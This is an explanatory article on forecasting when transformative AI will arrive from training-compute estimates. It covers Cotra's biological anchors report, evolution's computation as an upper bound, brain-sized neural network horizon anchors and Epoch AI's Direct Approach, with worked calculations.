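# Estimating when AI will arrive: machine-learning extrapolation against the compute used by evolution

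## How a compute estimate becomes a forecast date

Compute-based forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of ability. The forecaster estimates how much calculation ("compute") it would take to train such a system, then works out in which year a company or a government could afford that much. The method is appealing because, in the recent history of machine learning, AI systems grew more capable as developers used more compute to train them. Compute also has a unit and a price, unlike ideas and talent, so forecasters can measure its past growth and extend the trend.

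Estimating the compute is the hard part, because nobody has yet trained the kind of AI being forecast. Some forecasters extend measured trends in machine learning to much larger systems. Others add up the computation that all nervous systems performed during evolution and treat the total as an upper limit, since that much was enough for evolution to produce human intelligence. The estimates can differ by ten or more orders of magnitude, and some critics think neither kind is evidence about when AI will arrive.

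### Units and terms

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real-valued numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a speed. The amounts are so large that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is three OOMs more than 10^23 FLOP, and a doubling is about 0.3 of an OOM.

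A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are good, and training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Training takes far more compute than using the finished model. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which can run on a medium-sized computer but would have taken tens to hundreds of years to train on one.

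GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb for models of this type is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, which puts GPT-3's training compute at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

As of September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI training, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3, or 3.2 OOMs more. A larger run could exist without appearing on the list, because developers often publish too little to calculate training compute directly. In those cases, the institute infers the compute for language models from benchmark scores, using a procedure it describes in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*.

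Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition is based on the AI's effects, so a system doesn't have to think like a person or pass any particular test to qualify. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, narrows it to systems that can automate essentially all the human work that goes into speeding up science and technology. Forecasters have in mind a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

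### From a requirement to a date

The compute requirement is the FLOP needed to train a transformative system with the algorithms of a stated year. The year matters because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that by 2019, matching the best image-recognition system of 2012 took about 44 times fewer FLOP than that system had needed, a measurement forecasters often cite.

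Against the requirement stands what a developer can bring to bear in a given year:

effective compute = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress since the base year

TAI becomes affordable in the year when effective compute passes the requirement. (Some forecasters count algorithmic progress on the other side, as a requirement that shrinks every year. The crossing point is the same.) If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the waiting time follows from one division:

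years to arrival = (OOMs of the requirement − OOMs of effective compute today) ÷ OOMs of growth per year

Suppose the requirement is 10^35 FLOP and effective compute today is 10^27 FLOP, a gap of 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Suppose also that spending doubles every two years, that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and that algorithmic progress halves the requirement at the same rate. These trends add 0.15, 0.12 and 0.12 OOMs a year, or about 0.4 in total, so closing the gap takes about 20 years.

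Now suppose the true requirement is 10^37. The wait becomes 25 years, so the forecaster who said 20 was five years too early. Much of the argument over these methods concerns whether an estimate is "too low", meaning that it understates the compute requirement and so puts the arrival of AI too early.

In this example, being wrong by a factor of two about the compute requirement moves the date by less than a year, which is why forecasters tolerate inputs that would look far too rough in most other fields. An error in the growth rate matters more because it applies across the whole gap. At 0.3 OOMs a year instead of 0.4, the 20 years become almost 27, and the delay would be longer if the gap were larger.

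In practice, forecasters spread probability over a wide range of values for the compute requirement, so the forecast date is also a range of years with probabilities attached. The chance that TAI is affordable by a given year equals the probability that the requirement is no greater than that year's effective compute. For example, if a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the requirement is below 10^33 FLOP, and expects effective compute to reach 10^33 FLOP in 2045, then the forecast is a 30% chance of affordable TAI by 2045.

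Growth may not stay steady either. Spending on a single training run cannot keep doubling forever, because it would eventually take up the whole economy. Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, say 3% a year, growth in the example falls from 0.4 OOMs a year to about 0.25, and each further OOM of requirement adds four years instead of two and a half. High estimates of the requirement therefore delay the date by more than the simple division suggests.

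### Cotra's 2020 report

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, applied this framework most fully in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report of more than 200 pages including appendices. Karnofsky, who led the foundation at the time, called it the forecast he found most informative about transformative AI. Most later work adjusts the report's inputs or disputes its premises.

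Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation "trained" it. That question can reasonably be read in several ways, so she developed six hypotheses about how much computation would be needed with 2020 algorithms and gave each a weight. In the neural network hypotheses, the training horizon is how long a model must act, in subjective time, before it gets one useful learning signal. This would be a second for playing a slot machine and might be ten years for starting a company.

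| Hypothesis | What it takes as its guide | Central estimate, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | One human brain from birth to about age 32, times 1,000 | about 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model of roughly brain scale, with a learning signal every few seconds or minutes | about 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | A model of roughly brain scale, with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | about 10^33 | 10% |
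| Neural network, medium horizon | The same kind of model as at short horizon, with a signal every few hours or days | between 10^31 and 10^38 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same again, with a signal after months or years | about 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | All nervous systems from the first neurons to humans | about 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | A requirement beyond the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

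The neural network rows are an ML extrapolation that bases model size on the brain and data requirements on measured trends. Together they carry 65% of the weight, so the report, although its title refers to biology, relies mainly on machine learning.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to reproduce. Cotra assumed the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. She then raised the estimate by three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her own words, though she had reasons to raise it. Current models need far more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with useful expectations about faces, objects and language,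 which natural selection produced using compute that the lifetime estimate leaves out.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% mainly for an economic reason. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around a million dollars. If ten or even a thousand times as much compute were enough for a transformative system, some rich company would probably have built one already, or at least something with a huge economic effect. She therefore adjusted all six hypotheses, setting the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and discounting values between 10^23 and 10^27 on a sliding scale. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the others. A forecaster repeating the exercise today would have to discount higher values too, because developers have since trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP and better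 algorithms, and world economic growth is nowhere near 30% a year.

Cotra tested the genome anchor against past results in a similar way. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, over a hundred times fewer than GPT-3's parameters, and a mouse genome is about the same size. She calculated that if so few parameters were enough, a model with a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power could learn to pick up new video games after about $2.25 million of training. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complex new skills that quickly. Cotra considered this substantial evidence against the hypothesis. She still gave it 10% weight, largely because the genome might indicate how much slow, long-horizon experience an ordinary network needs.

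Cotra acknowledges that the weights are judgments. She set them partly from the top down, judging it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and about 80% likely that the long-horizon network's compute or less would be. She gave 65% to the four hypotheses that require the least compute, which left 15% for the long-horizon network and 10% for evolution. She could see how someone might put the 80% closer to a third, which would produce much later dates from the same model.

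The last 10% is the probability that the compute required with 2020 ideas is larger than the evolution anchor predicts, by any margin, rather than the probability that no amount would be enough. Cotra thought 25% was also defensible here, but did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. The framework offers no way to estimate how much larger the requirement would be, so when she computed dates, she made what she called a "somewhat conservative" assumption that in this case TAI does not arrive this century. As a result, the model's probability of TAI by 2100 cannot exceed 90%, however fast computers improve.

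To estimate when training would become affordable, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of GDP. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and the amount required would halve every two to three years. A training run requiring 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars at 2020 prices, so the forecast depends heavily on these trends continuing for decades.

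Astral Codex Ten reports the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) summarizes it as a median of about 2050 and a chance of roughly 15% by 2036. About half of the remaining 20% or so is reserved for compute requirements above the evolution anchor, and the rest covers requirements that fall within the six hypotheses but would still be out of reach in 2100.

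These dates are for when someone could afford one enormous training run, but TAI could arrive another way. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra thought it more likely that many interacting systems would bring about the change, much as many interacting technologies produced the Industrial Revolution. In that case, the date for a single run is a latest date, because cheaper routes may lead to TAI sooner. She also saw reasons to read it as an earliest date. One possible reason is that the money could be available before suitable data and training environments, which her compute requirement assumes are available. She decided to treat the result as a central estimate.

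Alexander tried the model with inputs he preferred. He raised the lifetime, long-horizon and evolution weights to 20% each, dropped the genome anchor, and cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP. He also assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in the price of computation, and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the faster algorithms and heavier lifetime anchor made the date earlier, partly offsetting most of the other changes. Forecasts from the individual hypotheses varied far more. Under his settings, four gave dates between 2030 and 2070, while the long-horizon network had only a 40% chance of success by 2100 and the evolution anchor probably implied no TAI this century.

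## The case for using evolution as a ceiling

Forecasters who use the evolution anchor as a ceiling on the compute needed for AI argue that if evolution produced human intelligence with about 10^41 FLOP, engineers, who can plan, should probably need no more than that to build AI.

The ceiling is more than 14 orders of magnitude above the training compute of Grok 4. Some forecasters who distrust more detailed estimates still find this one convincing, because it requires no theory of how anyone will build the AI.

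### Cotra's calculation

Cotra multiplied the time since the first nervous systems appeared by the computation that all nervous systems performed at a typical moment.

Almost all animals have neurons, so she dated the first neurons to when animals split off from other complex life. TimeTree, an online database of such splits, dates this one to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 2 × 10^16 seconds, and she used 10^16.

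For the computation at a typical moment, she used nematodes, a group of small and extremely common worms. Estimates of the number alive today run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she took 10^21. The nematode that biologists know best, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons). She assumed that one worm performs about 10^4 FLOP per second, or slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. The total is then:

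10^16 seconds × 10^21 creatures × 10^4 FLOP per second each = 10^41 FLOP

Nematode worms dominate an estimate of the computation it took to produce human intelligence because there are so many of them. On Cotra's figures, a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, a hundred billion times as much as a nematode, but there are more than a hundred billion nematodes for every person. The two populations therefore perform similar amounts of computation today, about 10^25 FLOP per second for the nematodes and 7 × 10^24 for the seven billion people she counted.

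Over the whole of evolution, worms have performed far more computation than humans, because tiny animals have probably always been about as numerous as they are now, while humans appeared late and were rare until recently. Even if seven billion people had been alive throughout the past 300,000 years, roughly the age of our species, they would have performed about 7 × 10^37 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the total, and the real human contribution is much smaller.

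Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode's and lived in a population as large as that of nematodes today. Nematodes stand in for small early animals in general, since humans do not descend from them. She wrote that she had not investigated these inputs very thoroughly and that more research could easily improve them. The range for the nematode population alone spans a factor of 100.

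Commentators also quote 10^43 and 10^45 FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) traces 10^45 to the forecaster Ege Erdil, who based it on the energy that the Earth received from the Sun rather than on neuron counts. He converted that energy into FLOP at the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computation can theoretically use. His figure is therefore an upper limit, and the amount that evolution actually computed must be lower.

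The origin of 10^43 is less clear. Karnofsky and others used it in an online debate about Cotra's report, apparently without deriving it. It probably comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human abilities.) One scene, set in 2006, is about an unnamed person who estimated the computation needed for AI from how much an evolutionary search would take.

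### From evolution's total to a limit for engineers

The argument from this total to a ceiling has four steps, and each needs a premise:

1. Evolution produced general intelligence using about 10^41 FLOP. The premise is that the activity of nervous systems is a fair measure of what evolution needed, even though it leaves out the world in which the animals lived.
2. Evolution searched blindly. Mutations arose at random, and selection favoured whatever helped animals reproduce, whether or not it made them more intelligent. The premise is that this made the search wasteful, and that evolution did not reach intelligence through extraordinary luck.
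3. Human designers can use computation at least as well as evolution did. This is the efficiency premise, and most of the disagreement is about it.
4. The compute requirement is therefore probably no higher than about 10^41 FLOP. The premise is that an AI with human-level intelligence would be transformative, and that its developers would have suitable data and training environments.

Ahuja and Schmidt list several of these assumptions, including one that equates human-level with transformative intelligence. That assumption seems fairly safe. Software that could do what people do would be easy to copy, so building it once would provide a very large workforce.

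The simplest argument for the efficiency premise is that designers could imitate evolution if they had no better idea. They could start with something like a randomly connected net of a few dozen cells, make random changes, and keep the versions that did best. Any improvement on this procedure would require less compute than evolution used, provided that running the artificial environment did not take too much.

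Cotra names two improvements on evolution that seem possible: smaller populations and less noisy selection. Populations in nature are as large as their food and habitat allow, and nothing adjusted them to save computation, so they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Natural selection was also very noisy. An animal with a slightly better brain might starve in a bad winter while its duller neighbour survived. Designers could test directly for the abilities they want, with much less influence from luck. They can also study existing brains, whereas evolution had no finished example to guide it.

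Machine learning offers some direct evidence. On Cotra's figures, training AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system, took less computation than evolution performed in one second. She reasoned that if engineers were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish. Instead, it beat professional players at the game. She makes the same point about recognizing objects and controlling movement. Animals were under strong pressure to do both well, and models have partly learned to do them with a tiny fraction of the computation. The comparison has grown more lopsided since she wrote. If evolution performed 10^25 FLOP per second, training Grok 4 took as much computation as about 50 seconds of evolution.

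These comparisons overstate how efficient engineers are, because language models learn from text that people wrote and so benefit from computation that evolution had already done. This does little to weaken the case for the ceiling, since whoever builds TAI will have the same text to learn from. A more serious limitation is that AlphaStar has a single skill. Engineers have found ways to produce many individual abilities with little compute, but the ceiling concerns general intelligence, including the ability to learn unfamiliar things from little experience, and the savings may not carry over to that.

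There is also some evidence against using evolution as a ceiling. Cotra cites a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, between human technologies and their natural counterparts. The human versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. If engineers were at the same disadvantage when searching for a mind, the requirement could be as high as 10^46 FLOP, and evolution's compute would not be a ceiling. But Christiano compared finished products, whereas the efficiency premise concerns how efficiently a design can be found. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at its designs and engineers usually take years or decades, so engineers may well be better at searching even when their products are worse.

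Cotra also argued from the scale of training that 10^41 FLOP would allow. A developer could train a model that performs 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 times her figure for the human brain, on as much data as current trends suggest it would need, or train a smaller model on far more data than the trends suggest. She doubted that even experts could justifiably be confident that such a run would fail, since few had ever considered one so large. This is an argument from ignorance, and it is a better reason not to be confident of failure than to be confident of success. That is consistent with her being 90% confident in the ceiling rather than certain.

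### Pinpointing and bounding

A forecaster can use the 10^41 figure to pinpoint the compute requirement, by treating it as the most likely value, or to set a soft upper bound, which the requirement probably doesn't exceed. Pinpointing requires a much stronger assumption about efficiency, that engineers would be about as efficient as evolution. The upper bound holds however much more efficient they are.

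In Cotra's report, the 90% figure uses evolution as a bound. Her evolution hypothesis is closer to a point estimate, because it supposes that human methods have barely improved on natural selection. She centred that hypothesis on 10^41 FLOP, with a long tail towards lower values.

She thought there was a case for centring the evolution hypothesis lower, because designers could improve on evolution, but decided against it. Her count of evolution's computation might already be too low. It omits the precursors of neurons, for example, and simulating the DNA of the simplest animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Some machine-learning researchers would also argue for a requirement well above evolution's total. And lowering the estimate by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the 10^38 FLOP of the long-horizon neural network hypothesis, which would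 be strange because the evolution hypothesis assumes that engineers' methods work less well.

Karnofsky gives the fullest defence of bounding in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's framework. Like Cotra, he doubts that a single enormous training run will produce TAI. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become more general, until some combination of them can automate enough of science. He also doubts that compute is the only major obstacle, because it could be prohibitively difficult to give an AI a huge number of attempts at the important tasks.

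For these reasons he does not think the framework can identify the most likely year. He contrasts it with climate models, which, as he understands them, estimate every major influence on temperature and combine them into a specific prediction. Cotra's model omits influences that will almost certainly matter. What Karnofsky takes from it is a sense of which probabilities a person could reasonably defend for a given date:

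| TAI by | His probability | Range he could sympathize with | Training affordable by then, on Cotra's projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough in some scenarios, but probably not for long-horizon tasks |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Models ten times the size of a human brain, on tasks that need massive computation for a single attempt |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% | As much computation as all animals in history performed |

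The evolution anchor supports the last row. On these projections, a developer could afford to repeat the computation behind natural selection by 2100. Researchers would also have had 80 years to solve the other problems, which is longer than programmable computers had existed when Karnofsky wrote. He would be "significantly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by 2100.

His estimate of two in three is still lower than the almost 80% from Cotra's own model. He deliberately lowers his estimates because he thinks that anyone predicting something so dramatic bears a burden of proof. On most topics, he would use "mildly surprised if it didn't happen" to mean a probability of 60 to 65%, but for TAI by 2060 he uses it to mean 50%. So a fairly confident bound on compute becomes a weaker bound on the date, because things other than compute could go wrong.

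Karnofsky returned to the subject in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, after Yudkowsky objected that knowing what one method requires tells us little about what a different, successful method will require. Karnofsky replied that a bound can hold even if the methods differ. As Cotra had noted, a method that needs less compute only brings TAI sooner, so the upper bound is still correct.

This defence works only if the compute-heavy route would succeed. Karnofsky judges that something not too far from the GPT design is a strong contender for TAI, given enough compute and decades of further innovation, and calls the claim "tentative and probably true." The evolution anchor depends less on any particular design, since it allows for evolutionary search as well as current ways of training neural networks, but its limit is about 1,000 times higher than even the long-horizon estimate.

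In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of TAI by a year as close as 2025 and understate it by a year like 2075. In the near term, data, safety testing or regulation could delay TAI even when the compute was affordable. By 2075, researchers would probably have found an entirely different path to it. The evolution anchor affects the forecast mainly at late dates, when the model is more likely to understate the chance.

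A ceiling alone gives no reason to expect AI later. Karnofsky accepts this and writes that people who expect TAI soon on unrelated grounds need not change their minds because of Cotra's report. He uses the report to challenge the common intuition that TAI is nowhere close and can safely be ignored. Even a very high ceiling is some evidence against that intuition if the world might reach it within a few generations.

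Whether the world might reach evolution's total compute depends on economic trends as well as biology. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that this total was too large to be relevant to dates. Karnofsky responded that Cotra used it mainly as an upper bound, and that this anchor alone implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century, because effective compute would reach roughly the middle of the evolution hypothesis's range by 2100. That result depends on the assumed trends, and Scott Alexander's settings probably pushed the date past 2100.

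The forecast depends heavily on whether evolution's compute is treated as an estimate of what AI will require or as an upper bound. A forecaster who relied on the evolution hypothesis alone would have a median arrival date of about 2100. Cotra's full model, which relies mostly on hypotheses that require less compute, had a median of 2052.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes AI forecasts, thinks forecasters should not concentrate much probability at the evolution anchor and then extend hardware trends over many decades to find a date. To expect TAI in 2090 on that basis, a forecaster would have to assume that approaches that need less compute will have achieved almost nothing by then. Kokotajlo doubts that developers will ever use anything near 10^41 FLOP to reach TAI, and treats the number only as a loose upper bound.

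Kokotajlo can therefore tolerate large errors in the estimate. He said that raising the anchor by six orders of magnitude would make only a minor difference to his conclusions. For a forecaster who uses the anchor to pinpoint when AI will arrive, the same correction would delay the expected date by 24 years if effective compute grows by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year.

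## The case for extrapolating machine learning

Evolution's total computation is at best a loose limit on how much AI will need. Forecasters who want a closer estimate usually start from existing machine-learning systems. They measure how those systems improve with more compute, then extend the trend to a system that could transform the economy.

Extrapolating the trend is easier than deciding where to stop, because nobody knows how large or how accurate a transformative system would have to be. Cotra took her stopping point from the size of the human brain. Researchers at Epoch AI used the point at which a judge could no longer tell a model's scientific writing from an expert's. Kokotajlo asked what engineers could build with a trillion times more compute than they had in 2020. These models date from 2020 to 2023, and many forecasters have since turned to other methods, but people still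 draw on these models when they argue about compute requirements.

### A model the size of a brain

Cotra's neural network anchors begin with the brain's computing power. Her figure of 10^15 FLOP per second comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation while investigating the question for Open Philanthropy. The simplest way to reach this figure is to count synapses. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 of them, and each passes on a signal about once a second. If each signal counts as one to ten FLOP, the total is around 10^15 FLOP per second.

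Many people find this too simple and suspect that brain cells do a lot of hidden computation. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra replied that the brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron. What happens inside a neuron would therefore have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse's signal to make up most of the total. Carlsmith had looked at various places where extra computation might occur and found most of them implausible. Cotra still allowed a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

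She then assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computing power, or 10^16 FLOP per second. Such a model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might lower the requirement by one order of magnitude. But human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, as in Christiano's comparison, and she thought this would raise it by about two.

These seconds are subjective. According to Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the report, a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second, which for reading is three or four words. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets through a thousand subjective seconds in every real second.

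Cotra's formula for the compute requirement is:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the model's computation per subjective second, 10^16 FLOP.
- H is the training horizon, in subjective seconds.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train that many parameters, where each data point is a stretch of experience that yields one useful learning signal. K and α come from measured trends in machine learning, and α is about 0.8.

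If α is 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. It also performs about ten times as much computation per second, so training it takes about 60 times as much compute. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power therefore produces about a 60-fold error in the estimate of training compute.

Cotra estimated the parameter count, P, from existing networks, which typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. She expected a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, since people react in about a quarter of a second and read about four words a second. A model performing 10^16 FLOP per second would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settled on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses and nearly 2,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. She chose a value below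 the middle of the range because she expected researchers to limit the number of parameters so that training would need less data.

These values are enough to work through a case. For K, Cotra uses 1,700 in an example elsewhere in the report about learning to play video games. For H, take 32 seconds, the middle of her short-horizon range:

1. Data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14.
2. Experience: 6.5 × 10^14 data points × 32 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^16 subjective seconds, or about 660 million years.
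3. Training compute: 2 × 10^16 seconds × 10^16 FLOP per second = 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

This is about 20 times the median she reports for short horizons, 10^31 FLOP. She calculated her medians from wide ranges for the inputs, so multiplying central values doesn't reproduce them exactly, and the 1,700 may suit the video-game example better than this one. Astral Codex Ten simplifies the formula to about 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon, which gives 3 × 10^31. An order of magnitude either way matters little here, because the training horizon can change the answer by far more:

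| Training horizon | Range | Middle value | Worked formula, FLOP | Cotra's median, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

Lengthening the horizon from one second to 32 years by itself raises the compute requirement by nine orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, it would take more than 17 years to close the gap between Cotra's medians for short and long horizons. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She told Filan that her estimate of the compute requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude when the other anchors are included.

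### How long the training horizon might be

The argument for a short horizon is that much useful work comes in brief, repetitive pieces. A language model gets a learning signal with every token it predicts. A customer-service model could learn mostly from whether each reply was suitable, without waiting for the end of the call. Cotra thought that short-horizon models, trained with methods similar to those used in 2020, could probably automate more than 5% of economically valuable labour or make it much more efficient.

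She doubted that this would be enough for a single model to transform the economy. Such a model would probably have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does, and stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is much less efficient than that. GPT-3 was trained on text that would take a person many lifetimes to read, yet it was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that depends on language. Stochastic gradient descent had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use. She therefore expected developers to use it to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach known as meta-learning.

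Natural selection seems to have done something similar with animals. It could favor a slightly better learner only through the number of offspring that animal left, and generations usually lasted months or years. Cotra took this as a reason to start from a horizon of months or years for meta-learning, so the long-horizon anchor uses evolution's timescale but not its total computation.

Developers might find ways to shorten the horizon. A human supervisor can reward a promising step immediately instead of waiting years for the result. A model could also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them to make long decisions, or skills learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played matches of about 20 minutes but trained with a horizon of about two minutes. The short horizon was enough because the system's fast tactics made up for its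 mediocre strategy.

A real system would learn different skills over different lengths of time, and the compute requirement depends heavily on how these lengths average out. In one simple model Cotra tried, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. With a share of 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. With a share of 20%, it is 4.4 years, which raises the compute requirement by more than five orders of magnitude. Cotra expected long tasks to dominate when she began her research, but she was very uncertain by the end.

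Later experiments supported parts of the formula and cast doubt on others. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* discusses results from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The data required did not simply rise in proportion to the horizon, so multiplying by H may overstate the compute needed for long horizons. However, this result does not account for sparse rewards, which could raise the requirement again. The compute needed did follow a power law in model size, with an exponent similar to that for other kinds of training, as the neural network anchors assume.

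In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind showed that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their model, Chinchilla, was smaller than its rivals and trained on more text. Their results suggested that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, which means an α of about 1 in the data term. When one forecaster put the new values into a copy of Cotra's model, the median requirement for the neural network anchors rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

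The discovery that models should be trained on more data per parameter gave developers better models for the same compute, but it made the anchors' forecast later. The anchors' formula uses the brain to fix the model's size, so needing more data per parameter can only raise the total compute. Under this formula, a smaller model that did the same work would not count as AI having arrived. This is a weakness in using the brain to set the size of an artificial network, and one reason to look for a stopping point based on what a model can do.

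### Text that a judge cannot tell from an expert's

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed such a stopping point in 2023. Their method, the Direct Approach, uses a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss measures how badly it predicts: the lower the probability it gave to the tokens that really came next, the higher the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss of many models, and Epoch AI's version of it is:

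loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, the loss that remains because even a perfect predictor cannot know exactly what a person will write next. Reaching E would take infinite compute, so a forecaster has to decide how close to E a model must get.

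Barnett and Besiroglu answer with a result from information theory. The excess loss above E, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence each token gives, on average, about whether a person or the model wrote the text. A judge can identify the model after a few words when the excess is large, but needs more text as it shrinks. If the judge would need more text than a task involves, the model's work on that task is practically indistinguishable from a person's.

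An ideal judge, who makes perfect use of every token, needs to read about 1.8 ÷ (excess loss) tokens on average to go from undecided to 90% sure. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its excess loss is about 0.23 according to the formula, so the judge would need about eight tokens.

Human judges need much more text than an ideal judge, so Epoch AI multiplies the ideal judge's reading by a slowdown factor with a median of 53. By this estimate, a human expert would need about 400 tokens of Chinchilla's writing, or a few paragraphs. The target length depends on the task. Epoch AI chose scientific research, because automating it would probably be transformative, and used the length of a scientific paper as a guide. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. An internal poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000.

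For a human expert to need 21,000 tokens, the excess loss would have to be about 0.0045, roughly 50 times lower than Chinchilla's. According to the scaling law, halving the excess takes about 90 times as much compute, even when developers divide it optimally between parameters and data. A fifty-fold reduction takes nearly six halvings, or about 11 orders of magnitude more compute. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the requirement is just below 10^35 FLOP.

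This is close to Cotra's medium-horizon estimate, although it uses no information about the brain. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the result depends heavily on the judge. A tenfold change in the slowdown factor changes the compute requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's poll put the factor between about 10 and 290, with 15% of the probability on either side, and that range alone gives requirements from 10^30 to nearly 10^40 FLOP. Epoch AI calls the factor perhaps the most subjective input, since nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot a model's writing. Researchers could measure it by experiment, which they can't do for the effective training horizon of a system that doesn't exist.

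### Why the Direct Approach gives an upper bound

If nobody can tell a model's work from a good scientist's, the model must be about as competent as the scientist. But a model could also do excellent research in a style that anyone would recognize as a machine's. Imitating people so closely also requires learning habits of phrasing that have nothing to do with science, and developers may find more efficient ways to automate good reasoning. For these reasons, Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound.

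Epoch AI doubted that its upper bound on the compute needed was more than a few orders of magnitude too high, provided developers kept building AI mainly by training large models to predict the next token. To turn the bound into an estimate, it measured how many orders of magnitude each value of the bound lay above 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, and kept five-sevenths of that distance. A bound of 10^35 FLOP becomes an estimate of about 10^32, which brings the date forward by about seven years if compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI chose the fraction by judgment.

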